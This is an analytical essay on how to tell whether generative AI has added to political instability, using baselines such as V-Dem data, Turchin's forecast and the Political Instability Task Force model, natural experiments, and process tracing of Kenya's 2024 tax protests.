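V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, has thousands of experts rate how democratic each country is. Its annual survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), calls a country "autocratizing" once small yearly losses add up to more than 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale of electoral democracy. The report counts 12 such countries in 2005, a record 50 in 2021, and 44 in 2025. Going by the start dates, 36 of those 44 had begun to decline by the end of 2022.

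That number may make the problem look slightly older than it is. V-Dem identifies a decline only after a substantial loss and then backdates its start, so more recent cases may still be added. The fall from 50 to 44 is not clearly an improvement, because some countries, such as Russia, left the list when their rulers had built a stable autocracy. Autocratization is also not the same as regime breakdown. Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those no longer are.

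AI could still have made things worse since 2022, for example by speeding up a decline that was already under way. But if the decline has only continued at the same rate, that isn't evidence that AI added to it.

War is another cause of unrest that has coincided with the spread of AI. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) counts 65 active armed conflicts in 35 countries in 2025, the most since the data begin in 1946, and more than 255,000 deaths. Most battle deaths came from the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, which nobody attributes to chatbots.

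Prices also rose sharply in most of the world in 2021 and 2022, and many poorer countries could no longer pay their debts. Sri Lanka ran out of foreign currency and defaulted in the spring of 2022. In July, crowds occupied the president's residence and he fled the country. ChatGPT came out four months later. If it had come out a year earlier, somebody would probably have attributed the uprising to AI.

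### Turchin's forecast

In January 2010 the journal *Nature* asked scientists what they expected by 2020. Peter Turchin, a biologist who had turned to the statistical study of history, predicted "growing instability" in the United States and western Europe. He based this on an updated version of Goldstone's stress index, which multiplies measures of popular hardship, competition among elites and the weakness of the state. No technology appears in it. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, give the formula for the last part:

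state fiscal distress = (national debt ÷ GDP) × share of people who distrust the government

If debt rises from 60 to 100 percent of GDP while distrust rises from 50 to 80 percent, this measure rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The index would nearly triple even if wages and elites stayed the same.

To test the forecast, Turchin and Korotayev counted antigovernment demonstrations and riots up to 2018. In the United States and Britain, both had fallen to low levels by 2010 and then rose roughly tenfold. In *A Chronicle of Revolution*, Turchin stresses that he had predicted a reversal, which simply extending the existing trend would not have predicted.

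Davies (2023), in *Peter Turchin's empty prophecies*, thinks Turchin was lucky with his forecast. Davies argues that the pandemic and the murder of George Floyd happened to make 2020 chaotic, and that the United States was already becoming unstable after the 2008 financial crisis when Turchin wrote. The point about 2020 is weak, because the counts end in 2018 and had already risen by then. The point about 2008 is harder to answer, because a forecaster with no theory might have expected trouble after the worst slump in decades.

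Other critics doubt that the theory is precise enough to test. Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* argues that Turchin sometimes defines elites by income and sometimes by rare positions such as elected office, which lets him find a surplus in almost any period. It also notes that only about 5 percent of recent American graduates were unemployed, too few to make up a mass of desperate aspiring elites.

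The forecast is also hard to use as evidence about technology. Demonstrations and riots surged after 2010 in France, Italy and Spain too, for which Turchin and Korotayev had no fully developed models. When five countries with different histories change at about the same time, a shared cause seems likely. It could be the financial crisis or the smartphone, which spread during the same years. The expansion of 3G lowered confidence in government in many countries, and distrust is one of the terms in Turchin's index. The index could therefore have risen partly because of smartphones, even though it has no term for them.

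The forecast is still a useful baseline for judging claims about AI. Turchin and Korotayev write that periods of heightened instability typically last 10 to 15 years, and Davies reports that Turchin's 2023 book, *End Times*, expects violence to grow through the 2020s. In *The Structural-Demographic State of America*, Turchin (2025) says that all his indicators worsened between 1975 and 2015, and sets out to check whether any have improved since. A theory that does not involve AI therefore already predicts further turmoil in the United States. Showing that AI matters would require finding more turmoil than this theory predicts, or turmoil in places where it does not predict any.

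### A baseline without AI

Turchin's forecast covers a few rich countries and gives no probabilities. The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA, produced a model that covers more countries and gives probabilities. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) examined 141 episodes of civil war, mass killing by the state and adverse regime change between 1955 and 2003. New episodes began in 1.9 percent of country-years. This is close to the 2 percent yearly risk of breakdown used in earlier examples, but the Task Force counts different outcomes, since it includes civil wars that the regime survives and leaves out peaceful transitions to democracy.

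Goldstone and colleagues matched 117 of these onsets with 351 cases of countries in the same region that were stable at the time. They then looked at what had distinguished the two groups two years before the trouble started. Out of the many variables they tried, they kept four:

| Risk factor | Compared with | Odds of instability multiplied by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 37 | 14 to 101 |
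| Armed conflict in at least four neighboring states | Fewer such neighbors | 22 | 3 to 142 |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | Low infant mortality (25th percentile) | 7 | 3 to 15 |
| State-led discrimination against a minority | No such discrimination | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.5 |

(Factionalism means a polarized, winner-take-all contest between blocs that pursue narrow interests. Regime type has five categories in the model, of which the table shows the riskiest.)

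With these four variables, the model correctly classified more than 80 percent of both the onsets and the stable cases. But onsets are so rare that most of its alarms would still be false. If the same accuracy held among 1,000 ordinary country-years, the model would identify about 15 of the 19 onsets and raise around 180 false alarms, so only about one alarm in thirteen would be right. A forecast like this can't show whether a particular country would have stayed calm without AI, but it can estimate how many countries should have an onset.

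A researcher could therefore fit the model to data from before 2022, add up the risks it predicts for every country in the following years, and compare the total with the number of outbreaks of unrest that occurred. If there were more outbreaks than predicted, the excess might be due to AI, especially if it were concentrated in the countries that used AI most.

The model's predictions were already getting worse before generative AI arrived. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it, and that it did relatively poorly in more recent years. The Arab Spring explained only part of the decline, and the paper concludes that the causes of instability change over time. If the model misses a wave of breakdowns in the late 2020s, it may be failing for the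 same reasons it failed in the 2010s rather than because of AI.

A baseline can also hide AI's effect. Suppose AI-made propaganda turns a partial democracy's politics into a bitter contest between factions, and the government then falls. Researchers using the model would attribute the fall to factionalism. Similarly, if AI eliminated the jobs that ambitious graduates expected, their anger could show up in Turchin's index as competition among elites. Researchers who adjust for factionalism or elite competition would then remove part of the effect they are trying to measure. To avoid this, they should use only values recorded before AI could have influenced them, although those values go out of date.

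Newer forecasting systems help with some of this. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) presents two very small models built with the Task Force's data, one forecasting a year ahead and the other two years. People can fully explain the models' predictions, which would make it easier to see why a forecast had gone wrong. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run a much larger system called VIEWS, which uses machine learning to forecast armed conflict every month, up to three years ahead. For 2026 it predicted more than 28,000 battle deaths in Ukraine. Its monthly updates can keep up with changing conditions, but it forecasts deaths in war, and many regimes fall with hardly any deaths.

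### The attributable share

Given a baseline, we can express AI's contribution as an attributable share, the part of a risk that would be absent without a given cause. The idea comes from epidemiology:

attributable share = 1 − (risk without AI ÷ risk with AI)

If AI raises a state's yearly risk of regime breakdown from 2 percent to 3 percent, then on average one in three breakdowns in a given year would not have happened that year without AI (1 − 2/3 = 1/3).

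Climate scientists apply the same formula to heat waves. They run a climate model with and without the greenhouse gases that people have emitted, and compare how often extreme heat occurs. Nobody has a model of world politics good enough for this, so researchers have to estimate the risk without AI from a statistical baseline or from places AI has not reached. Any error in that estimate carries over into AI's share of the risk. If debt and war had already raised the risk without AI to 2.5 percent, AI's share would be 17 percent instead of 33.

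The calculation assumes that AI only ever causes breakdowns. If surveillance saves some regimes while job losses bring down others, the effects offset each other, and the share could be near zero even though AI changed the outcome for many governments. The calculation also leaves out breakdowns that AI brought forward by a few months within the same year.

The shares of risk attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100 percent. Suppose a country's regime has a 1 percent risk of falling each year. An economic slump alone leaves that risk unchanged, as does the spread of AI alone, but together they raise it to 4 percent. Removing either one would bring the risk back down to 1 percent, so each has an attributable share of 75 percent. If the regime then falls, people could make a good case for blaming either AI or the economy.

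### How many breakdowns it would take to notice

Even if AI were responsible for a third of all breakdowns, it would be hard to tell from the totals. Among 170 states over five years, a yearly risk of 2 percent produces 17 breakdowns on average, and a risk of 3 percent produces 25.5. The number would vary by chance even if the risk never changed. Its standard deviation without AI is

√(850 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.1

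so the difference of 8.5 is about two standard deviations. By the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to see at least 25 breakdowns before ruling out chance. If AI really had raised the risk to 3 percent, they would see that many only a little more than half the time.

Waiting longer helps if the effect is large. Researchers would need about eight years of data to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 2 percent to 3 percent, and more than 180 years of data for a rise from 2 percent to 2.2 percent.

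Both figures are optimistic, since they assume that we know the risk without AI exactly, that it stays constant, and that breakdowns in different countries are independent. Breakdowns come in waves, as they did in 1848 and 1989. Goldstone and colleagues count 35 new episodes of instability from 1965 to 1974 but only 17 from 1995 to 2003. So the number of new episodes can halve, or presumably double, for reasons unrelated to AI.

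### Comparing people with and without AI

Researchers can learn more by comparing people or places that have AI with others that don't. Economists have already done this to study AI's effects on work and trading. None of the studies described here measured unrest, but they give some idea of which methods might work. No published study seems to have used such a comparison to measure generative AI's effect on protests or regimes.

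Italy provided a natural experiment at the end of March 2023, when its data protection authority acted against ChatGPT and OpenAI blocked access in the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks.

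Researchers could learn very little about AI's effect on regimes from a four-week ban on AI tools. If the yearly risk of a breakdown is 2 percent, the chance of one in any four-week period is about 0.15 percent. They could study something that changes faster, such as how many political fakes circulate, but only if people did not get around the ban within days.

Long-lasting restrictions by AI companies make it possible to compare countries with and without their services. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not offer their services in China or Russia. But the companies exclude mostly authoritarian or sanctioned countries, whose politics would differ from other countries' anyway, and people there can use Chinese models or disguise their location.

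Chatbot outages are closer to random, and they affect everyone who uses the service. Qiang Cheng and colleagues found that investors traded less during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some had been relying on it. If political posts of a certain kind became rarer whenever a chatbot went down, that would suggest people were using it to write them. But an outage of a few hours is too short to affect whether people trust their government. Researchers would also have to check that political news didn't cause the outage, since services sometimes fail when too many people use them at once.

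Language creates a more lasting difference in how useful AI is to people, because chatbots work better in English than in languages with little written material online. Researchers at Microsoft estimated in 2025 that countries where such languages dominate have about a fifth fewer AI users than their wealth and internet access would suggest. Speakers of different languages in the same country often also differ in income and political grievances, so simply comparing them would be misleading. It would be better to wait until a new model brings a sudden improvement in one language, then see whether unrest changes among people who speak it but not among neighbors who speak other languages.

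Companies also introduce products in some places before others. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer service workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant at different times, and found that the assistant raised their productivity by about 15 percent. A dispute over privacy rules delayed Meta's AI assistant in the European Union until March 2025, long after Americans got it. Such a delay is useful to researchers because it probably has little to do with how restless the population is.

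To measure the political effects of job losses from AI, researchers could compare districts where many people do work that AI can do with districts where few do, as Frey and colleagues did for industrial robots. The main problem is that the exposed districts tend to be cities full of office workers, and their politics may have been changing anyway. Researchers could check for this by repeating the comparison for elections before 2022. If the exposed districts were already moving in the same direction at the same speed, AI is probably not the reason.

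### When there is nobody left to compare

All of these methods work only if some people have no AI, or much less of it than others. Suppose everyone uses AI, and it raises the yearly risk of breakdown from 2 percent to 3 percent in every country. Comparing countries would show no effect, because the risk would be 3 percent in all of them. Researchers could only compare the world before and after AI, which also means comparing it before and after a pandemic, a burst of inflation and a major European war.

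Comparing countries can understate AI's effect on unrest if that effect crosses borders. If one country bans AI, its citizens may still see AI-made propaganda from abroad, and its exporters may still lose business to automated foreign firms. Its risk of unrest might then be 2.8 percent, compared with 3 percent in a neighboring country that uses AI. A researcher would conclude that AI adds 0.2 points. But if the risk without AI anywhere would be 2 percent, AI really adds a full point. Spillovers cause the same problem in studies of printing presses in German cities. The radio study in Rwanda could use villages far from any reception, but few places are that isolated from the internet.

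Even after everyone has access to AI, a company could delay a new feature for six months in randomly chosen regions, then compare political outcomes there with those elsewhere. Using whole regions would capture some of the spillover between friends and neighbors, which experiments on scattered individuals miss. But the comparison would only measure the effect of the new feature, since people in both groups would still have the earlier AI.

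### Following one event step by step

Most arguments will be about single events, such as the fall of one government, where there are no averages to compare. Historians and political scientists study such events by process tracing, which means breaking a causal claim into steps and asking what evidence each step should have left.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished several kinds of test. In a hoop test, a claim has to pass to stay in the running, but passing doesn't prove much. For example, a suspect must have been in town on the day of the murder, but so were thousands of other people. In a smoking-gun test, passing nearly settles the matter, but failing does little harm, because most murderers are not found holding the gun. With invented numbers, and starting from a 30 percent belief that the claim is true:

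| Test | Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance of passing if it is false | Belief after passing | Belief after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |

Kenya's 2024 tax protests are a useful test case. The government was heavily in debt and proposed new taxes, some on everyday goods. A software developer built a version of ChatGPT that explained the bill to ordinary people. Large marches began on 18 June, and a week later protesters broke into parliament and police shot many people dead. President William Ruto then refused to sign the bill. Anyone who claims that the chatbot caused this defeat is claiming that people used it, learned something that angered them and marched because of it, and that their numbers then forced Ruto to give in.

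For the chatbot to have contributed to the marches, it must have been available before they began, and many marchers must have used it or heard about its answers. It must also have told them something they had not already learned from the radio or TikTok. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues apply similar conditions to false information in Britain. Of the 66 items with little or no potential for harm, 17 were only slightly inaccurate and 19 were about trivial subjects. In 6 other cases, the people who believed the item lacked the means or motive to act on it, and the rest convinced too few people to do harm. A claim that AI contributed to unrest should be dropped if it fails any of these conditions.

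Smoking-gun evidence would be much rarer. It might be messages from before 18 June in which organizers in several towns decided to march because of what the chatbot told them. It might also be usage records showing that towns where the chatbot caught on early had larger marches than similar towns where it caught on late.

The rival explanation, that people marched because of the taxes, should be tested in the same way. It explains the start of the protests well, since Kenyans had also taken to the streets over new taxes in 2023, before the chatbot existed. It doesn't explain as well why the protests continued after Ruto gave up the bill. By then many protesters wanted him to resign, largely because of the police killings. The chatbot may have made the first crowds larger or better informed, but there would very likely have been protests without it. Although Ruto lost his bill and dismissed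 most of his cabinet, Kenya's regime survived.

Tracing works best when researchers collect the evidence quickly. People delete messages, companies discard usage records, and participants remember their motives differently once most people agree on what the revolt was about.

### What rival explanations predict

AI could contribute to unrest, or prevent it, in several ways, and each should leave a different pattern:

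| Channel | If AI is the cause | If something else is | Data that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Anger grows most among people in occupations AI can do, even where prices and interest rates are the same | Anger follows prices and interest rates, whatever work people do | Monthly payroll records by occupation and district, matched with votes and protests |
| Persuasion by chatbots | Opinions shift among regular users soon after a chatbot's behavior changes | Users and nonusers shift together, following the news | Surveys of people randomly assigned to different chatbots |
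| Fakes | People see the fake before they act, and unrest starts where it spread first | The fake spreads after the crowd has formed | Time-stamped posts, court records, interviews with participants |
| Help with organizing | Small groups without a party, union or church behind them begin to mount large protests | Protests grow mainly where established organizations call them | Organizers' messages, crowd sizes by sponsor |
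| Cyberattacks | Services fail first and trust falls afterward, and investigators find signs of AI tools | Services fail because the state has run out of money or staff | Forensic reports, budgets, dates of outages |
| Surveillance | Protests become rarer although people are as unhappy as before | Protests become rarer because conditions improve or the police hire more officers | Purchasing records, anonymous surveys, police budgets |

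Some of this evidence will be hard to get. AI companies hold the usage records and have reasons not to share them, and people in a police state may not answer honestly even in an anonymous survey. Signs of AI tools in a cyberattack would not prove that the attack would have failed without them.

Both predictions in the same row can come true. If AI eliminated office jobs during a period of high inflation, anger might rise with prices and also be concentrated in the occupations that lost jobs. Researchers should then check whether anger was greatest among people affected by both, as they found with mobile phones and economic downturns in Africa.

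### Forecasts registered in advance

After an upheaval, people can easily pick whichever row of the table fits it. Forecasters can prevent this by publishing their predictions beforehand, with a date, a probability and an exact definition of the outcome. Turchin's 2010 forecast had a deadline, but "growing instability" could have meant riots, assassinations or lost elections. Hammond's timeline for AI is more specific, though it gives few probabilities.

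Cincotta (2021) offers a better approach. In 2007, he and a colleague at the US National Intelligence Council used population projections and a simple statistical model to forecast where high levels of democracy would appear or disappear between 2010 and 2020. After the decade ended, he judged that the forecasts had done surprisingly well overall but had overestimated liberalization. The error is useful because it shows that something outside his model held democracy back in the 2010s, before ChatGPT was released.

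Two camps that disagree about AI's effects could publish rival forecasts. Suppose one expects 2 percent of 170 regimes to break down each year for the next five years, while the other expects 3 percent because of AI. A total of 25 breakdowns would be about five times as likely under the second forecast as under the first, and a total of 17 would be about five times as likely under the first. A total of 21 would be about equally likely under both, so it would provide almost no evidence for either.

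A total of 25 could also result from a debt crisis that neither camp foresaw. The camp that blames AI should therefore say in advance where the extra breakdowns will occur and what will precede them. It might predict that they will come mainly in countries where graduates' employment has fallen since 2022, and that the fall will come before the unrest. The other camp could draw up its own list of countries based on debt, war and factionalism. A breakdown in a country on both lists would not help us choose between the camps, so the countries to watch are those on only one list.
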